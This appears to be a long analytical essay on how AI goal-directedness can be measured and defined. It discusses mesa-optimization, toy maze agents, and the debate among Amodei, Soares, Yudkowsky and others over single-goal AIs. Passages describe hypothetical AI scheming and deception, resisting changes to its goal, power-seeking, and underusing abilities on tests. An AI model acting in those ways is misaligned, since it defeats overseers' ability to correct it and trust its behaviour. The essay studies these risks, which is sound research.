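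The method assumes that models use their abilities more fully on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model underuses its abilities on the subtasks too, the tester underestimates them and the model's goal-directedness score comes out too high. A low score is also ambiguous, because Everitt and colleagues test only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that stops after one measurement may be very effectively pursuing a different goal from its training, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly.

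### Different goals, same behaviour

A good score for one goal doesn't rule out others. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour, and researchers in that field have known for decades that the answer is rarely unique. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and treated its size as a key problem. Two of them are enough to see why. Imagine a system that always turns left at a fork:

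R₁(left) = 1, R₁(right) = 0
R₂(left) = 1, R₂(right) = 0.9

Going left is the best choice under both reward functions. But if going left now earns 0.5 less reward, a system with R₁ still goes left, while one with R₂ switches to the right. A third possibility is that the reward is the same everywhere, which makes going left as good as any other choice.

A system that makes mistakes may reveal more about its rewards, since it should make more mistakes when it has less to lose. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer still can't determine the rewards, even knowing exactly how often the system takes each action in each state, how noisy its choices are, and how much it discounts the future. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The action frequencies supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four frequencies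 in each state must add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free. The observer can't tell whether the system chose a move for its immediate reward or for where it led.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the true reward function is often unnecessary when all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome, as they do when you only want to copy a system's behaviour in the same setting. To predict behaviour in a new setting, you need to know more about the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the system in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, can identify the reward function up to a constant. This works only if the system is the kind of noisy maximiser they assume. Arghal and colleagues, whose own study also uses evidence from inside a model, think language-model agents are unlikely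 to meet the assumptions needed to identify a goal from behavioural experiments.

Even knowing the goal may not be enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) supposes that the observer knows what an AI is maximising, and that the AI knows exactly what each of its decisions leads to in its training environment. The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Now doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

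Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how treatment, blood pressure and health are connected. Both fit everything anyone observed in training, but they disagree about the new patients:

| | A works for | B works for | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it has learned one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| If it has learned the other | 80% | 40% | A |

We can't tell from the AI's record which model it has learned. With either model, its goal is for the patients to get well, and it would have scored the same on any behavioural measure applied to its training.

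They then prove when an observer can rule out at least one decision in a new situation. This depends partly on how common similar situations were in training, and observing the AI in several environments helps. An observer who knows that something about the environment will change, but not how, can't rule out any decision. Neither can an observer who doesn't know the AI's utility function, unless they assume some connection between what the AI wants and what they can measure. For instance, if the AI's private idea of health usually agrees with the medical test, the observer can again infer limits on its preferences, though looser ones.

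These theorems concern what an observer can prove. A tester may still have good reason to expect the re-routing robot to find its beacon in a new room, but that expectation depends on an assumption about which explanations are likely, and the behaviour alone doesn't supply that assumption.

### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to behavioural measures use special cases. In a grid without cheese, no strategy for finding cheese is better than any other, so even a mouse that moves at random is searching optimally. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They worry that a behavioural definition would count every system as pursuing whatever it can't affect.

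MEG avoids this because, when every policy earns the same utility, the noisy maximiser is a uniform guess and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so a zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but this can be fixed by putting cheese in the grid and testing again. They also accept that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could help separate wanting something from being able to get it. A stone can't do better than chance at reaching cheese, so the numerator and denominator of the GD fraction are both zero and the stone gets no score, which seems right.

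Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. An experimenter can separate any two of these possibilities, as moving the beacon separated it from the dock. But there is always a further distinction to draw, and all three measures need somebody to decide in advance which distinctions matter.

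They also point out that real agents interact with other agents. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester can avoid this by holding the second mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. The score is then valid only against that opponent, just as Stockfish's record against people doesn't show how well it would play against other engines.

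They also think that looking inside the system wouldn't settle the matter. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, so a detector trained on some of them may miss the rest. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. Behavioural measures avoid both problems because they don't depend on how the system works, but this also means we can't use them to learn how it works.

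Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in larger systems because the networks only sorted data points and had no outcome to pursue. The classifiers also read raw weights, whereas most researchers who look for goals study a network's activity while it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

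They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their own definition relative. But two testers who agree on the goals, the alternatives and the environment should get the same score, so the definition isn't arbitrary, just as Dennett's stance isn't.

### What a high score shows

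The three measures bear very unevenly on the four claims of the opening section.

Of these claims, the measures come closest to testing *reliability*, although none of them measures how often a system succeeds. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon almost certainly counts as an agent, and a language model can get full marks on Everitt and colleagues' measure while building poor towers, if it can't build better ones. To show reliability, a tester needs both a high score and frequent success across the range of obstacles that the claim is supposed to cover.

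None of the scores establishes that a system *represents* a goal. AlphaGo's policy network would probably look like an agent by the first measure, and so would a giant table of moves that played equally well.

A high score doesn't establish *unity* either. The triangle that changed balloons halfway counted as an agent once the researchers allowed for changes of goal. The language models that scored well in the world of blocks were working towards whatever the prompt told them to build, and a model could try hard at every task it is given without having one goal behind them all.

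As for *narrowness*, the windy grid shows that an agent with a broad goal can look as if it has a narrow one because it takes the nearest way to satisfy it. A test of whether a system would give up everything else for its goal must give it something else to lose. The mouse could only get the cheese or not, and the language models could only build better or worse towers, so neither had anything else to sacrifice.

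## What a goal inside a system could be

Researchers need some idea of what to look for inside a system before they can test whether it represents a goal, or whether one goal governs all of it.

Four imaginary agents illustrate the main candidates. An experimenter trains each of them in the same twenty mazes, ten lit and ten dark. Every maze has a piece of cheese beside a small heater. By the end of training, all four agents reach the cheese every time.

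- The *lookup table* reads a number at the entrance to the maze and then looks up a stored move for each square it steps on.
- The *reflex agent* turns towards the stronger smell of cheese. If it bumps into a wall, it follows the wall until the smell gets stronger again.
- The *planner* has a map of the maze, a number for the value of cheese, and a procedure for comparing routes.
- The *double planner* has a light sensor and two planners. In lit mazes the sensor gives control to a planner that aims at cheese, and in dark mazes to one that aims at warmth.

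### Four ways to reach the cheese

The lookup table has no goal in the internal sense. It contains entries such as "maze 7, third square: turn left", and none of them represents the cheese. The cheese affected the table only during training, which kept the moves that led to it.

The planner works quite differently. For each route on its map it calculates

score = v × c − 0.01 × (number of steps),

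where c is 1 if the route ends at the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the value of cheese, which training has set to 1. A twelve-step route to the cheese scores 0.88, a twenty-step route scores 0.80, and staying at the entrance scores 0. The planner takes the route with the highest score.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) would count the planner as an optimizer because it searches for the route that scores best. The training procedure is also an optimizer, since it searches for network weights that do well on the *base objective*, which the developers chose. If the resulting network also searches, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and calls the objective it uses its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good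 results, not one that somebody wrote.

The two objectives can therefore differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to search for doors or for red things, and its behavior in training looks the same either way until it meets a blue door. The double planner has the same problem in the dark, where it learned to look for warmth because the cheese was always next to the heater.

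A goal can also guide behaviour without any search. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a system that represents the goal state, compares it with the actual state and acts to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. A system can also combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one path to a big cheese that collects a blue cheese on the way, and another that collects a pink one. If the rat stores only behaviour, it can combine only the paths, and averaging them may take it straight to the big cheese and past both small ones. If it instead combines the goals and then works out a path, it collects all three.

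Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that training builds up many "shards". A shard is a motivation that becomes active in certain situations because acting on it earned reward in similar situations before. Several can be active at once. Someone at a party may have one shard that responds to the cake and another that responds to the friend who knows about their diet. Some shards are little more than reflexes, while others can make plans. The double planner is an unusually simple case, with two shards that are never active together.

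Reflexes can look like planning. Okasha describes how Portia spiders hunt. They seem to scan the terrain and then take a long detour around an obstacle, losing sight of their prey on the way. Experiments suggest that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about whether it can see horizontal lines, rather than planning the detour. The rule usually leads it to the prey.

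*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that the task will affect which structure training produces. Its second part, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, says that a network of highly tuned heuristics may be enough for many tasks. But the best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time used a hand-written search procedure, and the paper argues that a network without one would plausibly have to learn something like it to play well. AlphaGo's policy network may have learned such a procedure, but we could only find out by experimenting on the network itself.

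### Three changes to the maze

The experimenter now tests the agents without further training. First she moves the cheese to another corner and leaves the heater where it was. Then she puts the cheese back and blocks the usual route. Finally she removes the barrier, takes each agent to a separate box, feeds it cheese that makes it ill, and returns it to the maze.

| | Cheese in a new place | Barrier on the usual route | Cheese now worthless |
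|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Goes to the old place | Pushes against the barrier | Goes to the cheese |
| Reflex agent | Follows the smell to the new place | Usually gets around it | Goes to the cheese |
| Planner | Goes to the new place | Takes another route | Stays at the entrance |
| Double planner, light on | Goes to the new place | Takes another route | Stays at the entrance |
| Double planner, light off | Goes to the heater | Takes another route | Goes to the heater |

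The first two changes distinguish the lookup table from the other two agents, but the reflex agent handles them almost as well as the planner does. Only the third change distinguishes the reflex agent from the planner. The bad meal changes the planner's v from 1 to −1, so the twelve-step route now scores −1.12 and staying put scores 0. Because the planner uses v in every maze, the change affects what it does even in mazes it has never entered. The reflex agent has no such value, so it follows the smell as before and, at best, spits the cheese out when it gets there.

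In the dark, the double planner still walks to the worthless cheese because it is seeking warmth from the nearby heater. An experimenter who tried only this change would probably attribute the behavior to habit, but could discover the agent's goal by moving the cheese away from the heater.

### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists call the third change *outcome devaluation*. Since Anthony Dickinson's work in the 1980s, they have used it to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that animals perform habits without the goal in memory.

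*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes an experiment in which mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before one test, each mouse could drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes. Before another, it could drink a different flavour. The mice drank about the same amount both times, so any effect of fullness alone should have been similar in both tests. But mice with limited training pressed significantly less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one. They apparently considered what the lever would bring them and whether they still wanted it.

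The lever delivers nothing in such a test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that if the reward arrived, the animal could learn from it during the test. The experimenter wants to know whether the animal can combine two things it already knows, that pressing the lever brings this food and that this food is no longer any good.

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that devaluing the food affects an animal's responses after moderate training but not after overtraining. So with more training, an animal may go from something like the planner to something like the reflex agent while its everyday behaviour stays the same. But *Expected Value of Control* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

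The test can also make goal-directed behaviour look like habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this happens when the devaluation is too weak. A rat that still quite likes the food has good reason to keep pressing.

The test can also misclassify machines. If no experience could change the planner's v, the planner would keep going for the cheese after the bad meal, just like the reflex agent, even though it has a goal. The reflex agent would pass if it had one more reflex, to avoid any smell that had preceded illness. The result is therefore evidence about internal structure, which the experimenter has to weigh together with other tests. Okasha likewise doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria, because the link between representations and behaviour is too indirect.

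We can run a version of the test on an AI agent that books train tickets by telling it that the trip has been cancelled. If it keeps comparing fares, either the news didn't change its goal or its search for tickets no longer depends on the trip.

### Two goals without unity

The double planner has internal goals that are as real as the planner's. What it lacks is unity, and a little trading shows why.

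Suppose the agent owns the heater and ten crumbs of cheese, and each of its planners looks ahead only until the light next changes. While the light is on, a trader offers one crumb for the heater. The cheese planner accepts because it gives warmth no value, and the agent now has eleven crumbs. When the light goes off, the trader offers the heater back for two crumbs, and the warmth planner accepts. The agent has the heater back but only nine crumbs, one fewer than it started with.

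No utility function over crumbs and heaters fits these choices. In the first trade, the agent prefers eleven crumbs without the heater to ten with it. In the second, it prefers nine with the heater to eleven without. A single ranking would therefore have to place nine crumbs and a heater above ten crumbs and a heater, but with the light on, the agent always prefers ten. A single ranking could fit if the state of the light were treated as part of each outcome, but with enough additions of this kind, any behaviour fits some ranking.

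A single planner can value two things without this problem. If it valued the heater at 1.5 crumbs, it would turn down both trades regardless of the light.

Okasha's name for this property, in the book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) and again in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, is "unity of purpose". In people it has two components:

1. Their goals support one another, or at least don't clearly conflict.
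2. Their actions tend to further their goals.

The double planner fails the first condition because each of its planners will sacrifice the other's goal for a tiny gain in its own. It also fails the second over a whole day. Each trade served the goal of the planner in control at the time, but the agent ended up with less cheese and no more warmth.

Okasha developed the idea to explain when biologists can sensibly treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. This works only if the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to that one goal. An ant infected with the liver fluke, a parasite, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. A sheep is more likely to eat it there, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of what the ant does still helps it survive, so a biologist who expects all its behaviour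 to serve one goal will misunderstand it.

Conflict can also arise within an organism. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant X chromosome that disrupts the production of sperm with a Y chromosome. This is bad for the fly, which makes far fewer viable sperm, but good for the chromosome.

In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that Okasha's condition is too strict if read literally, since hardly any organism is free of such conflicts. Okasha allows minor departures, but Wilson argues that unity then comes in degrees, and it becomes less clear when a biologist should stop treating the whole organism as an agent. Humans can also be agents despite a good deal of disunity.

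Most machines will also fall short of strict unity somewhere, so a more useful measure is *coherence*, the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. The double planner, for example, is perfectly coherent as long as the light switch stays in the same position.

Hubinger and colleagues assume in a footnote that internal search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, but they add that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The double planner shows that it isn't sufficient, because both of its parts search and the whole is still incoherent.

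### Whether structure belongs in the definition

A much larger lookup table could have an entry for every possible maze, every position of the cheese and every meal the agent might have had. It would pass all three of the experimenter's tests, which raises the question of whether it has the goal of getting cheese.

The philosopher Ned Block raised the same question about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a machine for holding typed conversations of up to an hour. Because only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, programmers list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one, and prints its next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays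 belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

On Block's view, an intelligent system need not work the way people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours. He excludes only certain kinds of processing, and replying from the list of conversations is a clear case. He answers the complaint that he has simply changed the meaning of "intelligent" with the story of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who found this out would stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, without feeling that the word had changed its meaning.

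The argument carries over to goals fairly well. Whoever filled in the giant table had to work out the best move in each maze with the cheese in mind, so the goal was in the designer's mind, as with the thermostat. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's reasoning and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a sufficiently careful observer could tell that the machine isn't intelligent without opening it.

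Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, took the opposite view from Block in a forum post about goals. Shimi argued that people want to know whether an AI is goal-directed because they want to know whether it will be safe and useful, and that both depend only on what it does. Two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table.

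The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Doctors care about malaria because of what it does to patients, yet they define it by the parasite, which causes the symptoms and helps predict what will happen next. A goal may likewise cause the behaviour we care about, in which case it makes sense to define it by what it is inside the system.

Shimi later called this earlier writing confused and clarified it in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. Shimi favours Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires, and had not meant to argue for behaviourism, the view that we should do without mental concepts altogether. Shimi also stresses the original post's point that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do. Shimi still maintains that researchers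 need a clearer account of which behaviours to expect from goal-directed systems, and that even a structural definition would have to imply something about behaviour.

A commenter on that second post asked about deception, since a system with a goal could temporarily imitate almost any behaviour. Shimi replied that such a system would eventually have to act in a goal-directed way to achieve anything. That may be true, but a developer would want to know about the goal before then.

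In practice the two sides are close. A maze of 100 squares, each open or blocked, has about 10³⁰ possible layouts, so nobody will ever build the giant table or test an agent in every maze. Testers see only a small sample of behaviour, and they need to know something about the agent's internal structure to predict the rest.

Okasha separates the question of what makes a process goal-directed from the question of how we can tell. People usually tell by watching behaviour, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is what makes a process goal-directed. A salmon may swim towards its home stream after the stream has dried up, and so have a goal it will never reach. Defining a goal as an inner representation explains this more easily than defining it by the outcomes a system achieves.

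Using separate names for the two senses avoids much of the disagreement. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares this to a standard case in computer science, where a machine with only one possible next step at each point emulates a machine that can have several. The emulator behaves like the second kind of machine, though its mechanism is still that of the first. Similarly, the giant table is goal-oriented in the behavioural sense but not the internal one.

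### Goals or just heuristics

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, are sceptical about internal goals in general. They criticise the argument that trained AIs will probably scheme, meaning pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, because far more possible goals would lead an AI to pretend than to be sincere. Belrose and Pope think this argument treats an AI's goal as something that exists before its behaviour and explains it, a view they call "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate. On this view, people may describe the result as a goal if that sums up the behaviour neatly, but there is no true goal underneath.

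They argue first that a separate place for the goal would be inefficient, because an AI able to pursue any inserted goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current one. Training a whole network for a particular task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. This is a good reason to doubt that trained AIs will have what Soares calls a "goal slot", a separable part that holds the objective the rest of the system works towards. But a system can represent goals without storing them in one place. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they criticise, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness for this reason.

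Their second argument is that we may learn little about what a system does even from an explicit inner objective. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model writes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. What the system does depends on both the classifier and the plans the language model writes. If N is enormous, the chosen plan may be absurd, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect a cunning plot to prevent lawsuits, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give such a plot an especially low estimate.

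This is a useful warning against trusting labels, but it doesn't show that the system lacks an inner objective. The system does search for a low score from the classifier, and "avoid lawsuits" was a poor description of what that score measures.

Belrose and Pope also use an old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. They think there is no precise answer, since nothing in the physical world has goals with exact contents. But an inexact goal can still be a real one, and the frog clearly isn't aiming at water lilies under either description.

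The planner in the maze is a more direct reply to goal reductionism. Its v is a physical state that exists before the agent takes a step. If the experimenter changes v from 1 to −1, the agent stops going to the cheese in both familiar and new mazes. The goal explains the behaviour in this system, because someone who knew about v could have predicted that behaviour from one fact, while a list of the planner's past responses wouldn't have helped with the new mazes.

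Belrose and Pope anticipate part of this reply. They point out that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than the goal. But the angle of a car's front wheels explains the car's path, even though the angle also can't change without changing where the car would go in some situation.

For the reflex agent, however, goal reductionism is correct. "It wants the cheese" is a convenient summary of two reflexes, and the agent contains no separate goal. Whether realism or reductionism is correct therefore depends on the system, and for trained networks this is largely an empirical question.

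Belrose later described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", a fallback for readers who weren't persuaded by the main objection. The main objection is that a larger number of possible schemers doesn't show that training is more likely to produce one. This would apply even to an AI with a goal as explicit as the planner's.

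## How reliable success is mistaken for a single obsession

Suppose the agent that booked the ticket to Leeds does the same for thousands of customers. When a site crashes it tries another, and when a train is full it finds an earlier one. Somebody who hears about this might reason as follows:

1. The agent reliably gets tickets.
2. So it contains a goal of getting tickets.
3. So getting tickets is its only goal.
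4. So it cares about nothing else and would sacrifice anything for a ticket.

This argument moves from reliable success to an internal representation of the goal, then to a single unified objective, and finally to caring about only one thing. Each step can fail. A giant lookup table can reach the cheese in every maze without representing cheese. The double planner represents cheese, but in the dark it heads for the heater. A planner that values the heater at 1.5 crumbs has one consistent ranking, but that ranking covers two things.

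Nobody concludes that a postman who delivers in all weathers cares only about delivering mail. The same inference is more tempting with AI, partly because of the examples and vocabulary that writers on the subject use.

### What invites each step

Chess programs make it easy to infer an internal goal from reliable success, because Stockfish has both. Someone who learns the word "goal-oriented" from this example will expect the two to go together in a trained network as well, although nobody programmed a goal into the network. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour by outcomes alone, but then introduces Stockfish as a program that "has a clear goal", which sounds like a description of its internals.

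The idea that a goal-oriented AI has a single goal comes largely from the use of singular nouns. MIRI's definition mentions "a specific long-term outcome". Its example of an obstacle is about an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, and its example of goal change is about an AI that optimises "goal 1" and would avoid becoming one that optimises "goal 2". The singular keeps these sentences short, but readers can easily take it as a claim about how many goals the AI has.

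"Its utility function" has the same effect and sounds more technical. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so the phrase always refers to something. People also use the phrase loosely. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the forum user nostalgebraist notes that writers often say "utility function" or "preference ordering" where they could have said "goal".

The idea that a goal-oriented AI is obsessed with one narrow goal comes from the example of an AI that makes paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes the AI's utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts, so the trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first and the AI never has enough.

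A longer version of *Paperclip maximizer* recounts that many people also took the example to be about an AI that was told to make paperclips and obeyed too well. Yudkowsky has since explained that it was meant to describe people trying to give an AI some other goal, only for its internal processes to settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The AI in the popular version has one narrow goal because a factory owner gave it one narrow order. Paperclips in Yudkowsky's version stand for whatever training happens to produce, which could be one strange goal or many.

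### Two complaints about the assumption

nostalgebraist's post, from 2022, complains that writing on AI safety almost always takes a whole bundle of assumptions for granted. An AGI has a single terminal goal, meaning one that it pursues for its own sake. Nothing inside the AI will ever change this goal. And the AI's outermost process, which nostalgebraist calls a "wrapper", decides which of its abilities to use at any moment according to what serves the goal.

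The wrapper supplies none of the AI's skill. An AI that played chess for the sake of paperclips would still need a routine aimed at winning at chess, because "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify which piece to move. The same is true of planning, proving theorems and working out what other people are thinking. If all of the AI's competence lies in routines like these, it's unclear why it must also have a wrapper. People have very general abilities that they put to one use after another, and they outdid the other apes even though their goals change over the years and they often welcome the change.

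nostalgebraist accepts the familiar argument that an AI with a wrapper would resist changes to its goal. But that argument explains why such an AI would keep its wrapper, and nostalgebraist wants to know how it would have got one.

This complaint is mostly about whether an AI's goals are permanent. In a footnote, nostalgebraist explains that the question is whether an AGI must have fixed preferences, and that it doesn't matter whether they must be consistent. So an AI with a hundred goals would still have a wrapper if the list and the weights never changed. An AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are. nostalgebraist thinks this difference could decide whether humanity faces an inevitable catastrophe or just stops being the dominant species, which would also be pretty bad.

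Amodei makes a different complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He objects to an argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. According to this argument, developers train an AI on many kinds of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The AI would therefore learn to seek power in general, and then do so in the real world at people's expense.

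Amodei objects that this argument has hidden assumptions, including that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose their actions purely for their consequences. According to him, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex and inherit many humanlike motivations, or personas, from human writing. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

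His phrase combines several claims that can be true separately. "Single" and "coherent" describe unity, and "narrow" describes what the goal covers. The argument he describes doesn't obviously depend on any of them, since it begins with an AI that learns to pursue many different goals. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and especially useful to an agent that isn't yet sure what it will want.

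The argument does depend on the AI generalising from its training tasks to seeking power in the world. Amodei doubts this too, because in his experience of building AI systems, predictions from first principles about how a model will generalise have repeatedly been wrong. This objection would still apply to an AI without a single goal such as making paperclips.

He doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary. He puts forward what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version of the pessimistic view:

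- AI models develop many strange behaviours that nobody intended, for many different reasons.
- Some of these behaviours will be coherent, focused and persistent, and more of them may be as models learn to work on longer tasks.
- Some will also be destructive, at first towards individuals and later perhaps towards humanity as a whole.

For example, a model might learn from science fiction that AIs are expected to rebel. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it's playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, without having worked out that power is useful. Amodei considers catastrophe a real risk, but doesn't think anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable.

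This account requires far less than a single overall goal. A model that treated the world as a video game in one unusual situation and behaved well in every other would have no such goal, but it could do terrible damage before the situation ended.

### What Soares and Yudkowsky meant

Well before Amodei's essay, Soares had denied holding the view that Amodei criticises. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making* (2023), he rejects the claim that any practical AI will be cleanly organised around one objective, with a "goal slot" that developers only need to fill correctly. He expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" of interconnected kludges, and he expects such a mind's eventual behaviour to depend on how it happens to resolve the tensions between its parts.

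On this view, the lack of a goal slot makes the problem harder. Soares mentions the "diamond maximizer" problem, meant to make researchers think about how to build a mind that cleanly pursues a particular objective. People often respond with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Soares thinks these miss the point, because the AI would still be a pile of kludges and nobody would know how it would develop.

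He also thinks it will usually be reasonable to talk as if such an AI is "pursuing some objective", to the extent that it can find actions that force the future into a narrow range. This is the behavioural sense, and it's compatible with the AI's internal workings being messy. Separately, he predicts that an AI will have become oriented around a particular goal by the time it is fully superintelligent.

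Amodei's description is wrong about the early AIs that Soares has in mind and closer to right about the later ones. Even for the later ones, Soares openly predicts unity rather than quietly assuming it. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is even more open in predicting that artificial superintelligence will be callous and deceptive by default, and it acknowledges that this seems to go against what we observe in people and language models.

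Carelessness only partly explains the misunderstanding. Soares admits that the way he expressed his other beliefs could have given people the wrong impression, and nostalgebraist had found the same assumption in many posts.

A commenter on Soares's post gives an example of how an AI could be unified while wanting more than one thing. An AI that likes watery-looking stuff discovers that water can be "light" or "heavy", depending on which form of hydrogen it contains. One part of the AI might favour light water and another part heavy water, so that it keeps undoing its own work. Or it might settle on using 90% of its resources to make heavy water and 10% to make light. The commenter takes Soares to be predicting only that very capable AIs won't keep undoing their own work. An AI that kept to a fixed split would be perfectly unified.

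Yudkowsky answered Amodei more directly, in a reply that thezvi quotes while accusing Amodei of "clear strawmanning". He writes that he and others talked about a superintelligence that wants one thing because it makes the mechanics easier to explain. In his view, one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would produce exactly the same results, and the number of things it wants "bears zero relevance to anything". He adds that such an AI would be monomaniacal only in the sense that people are, since people want a great many things but ignore the chance to arrange specks of dust into heaps with a prime number of specks.

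### A budget of 100 units

We can test this reply with a small calculation. An AI divides 100 units of resources among paperclips (p), staples (s) and human welfare (h) in whatever way gives the highest utility. All logarithms are natural.

| Utility function | Paperclips | Staples | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2p + 3s | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| log p + log s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| log p + log s + 0.01·log h | 49.75 | 49.75 | 0.5 |
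| p + 0.01·log h | 99.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

With 2p + 3s, a unit spent on staples always adds 3 and a unit spent on paperclips always adds 2, so the AI never has a reason to make a paperclip. With logarithms, each further unit adds less than the one before. Once the AI has p units of paperclips, making more adds utility at a rate of 1/p, and the AI does best when the rates for paperclips and staples are equal. People get nothing in either case, because human welfare doesn't affect the total. So far Yudkowsky is right, and adding more kinds of office supplies wouldn't help people.

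Adding a small term for human welfare makes a difference, but how much depends on the other terms. When all the terms are logarithmic, each thing gets a share of the budget in proportion to its weight, so human welfare gets 0.01/2.01 of it, or about half a unit. When the only other term is a linear one for paperclips, human welfare gets only 0.01 units. This is because each further unit of paperclips always adds 1 to the objective, while further spending on people adds 0.01/h per unit, where h is the amount already spent on them, and that rate falls to 1 when h reaches 0.01.

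The gap widens as the AI's resources grow. With a million units, human welfare gets nearly 5,000 in the logarithmic case and still only 0.01 in the linear one.

People get even the half unit only because the formula uses 0.01·log h. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any amount of human welfare is infinitely better than none. If we use 0.01·log(1 + h) instead, the first bit of welfare adds utility at a rate of only 0.01 per unit, compared with 0.02 for more paperclips or staples at the 50/50 split. People then get nothing until the budget passes 200 units.

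The number of goals therefore matters less than what the goals are about and how quickly each one levels off. But "zero relevance" is too strong, because a longer list has more chances to include something good for people. Yudkowsky answers that each chance is so small that a hundred of them still add up to almost nothing, much as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are hardly more likely than one to produce Shakespeare.

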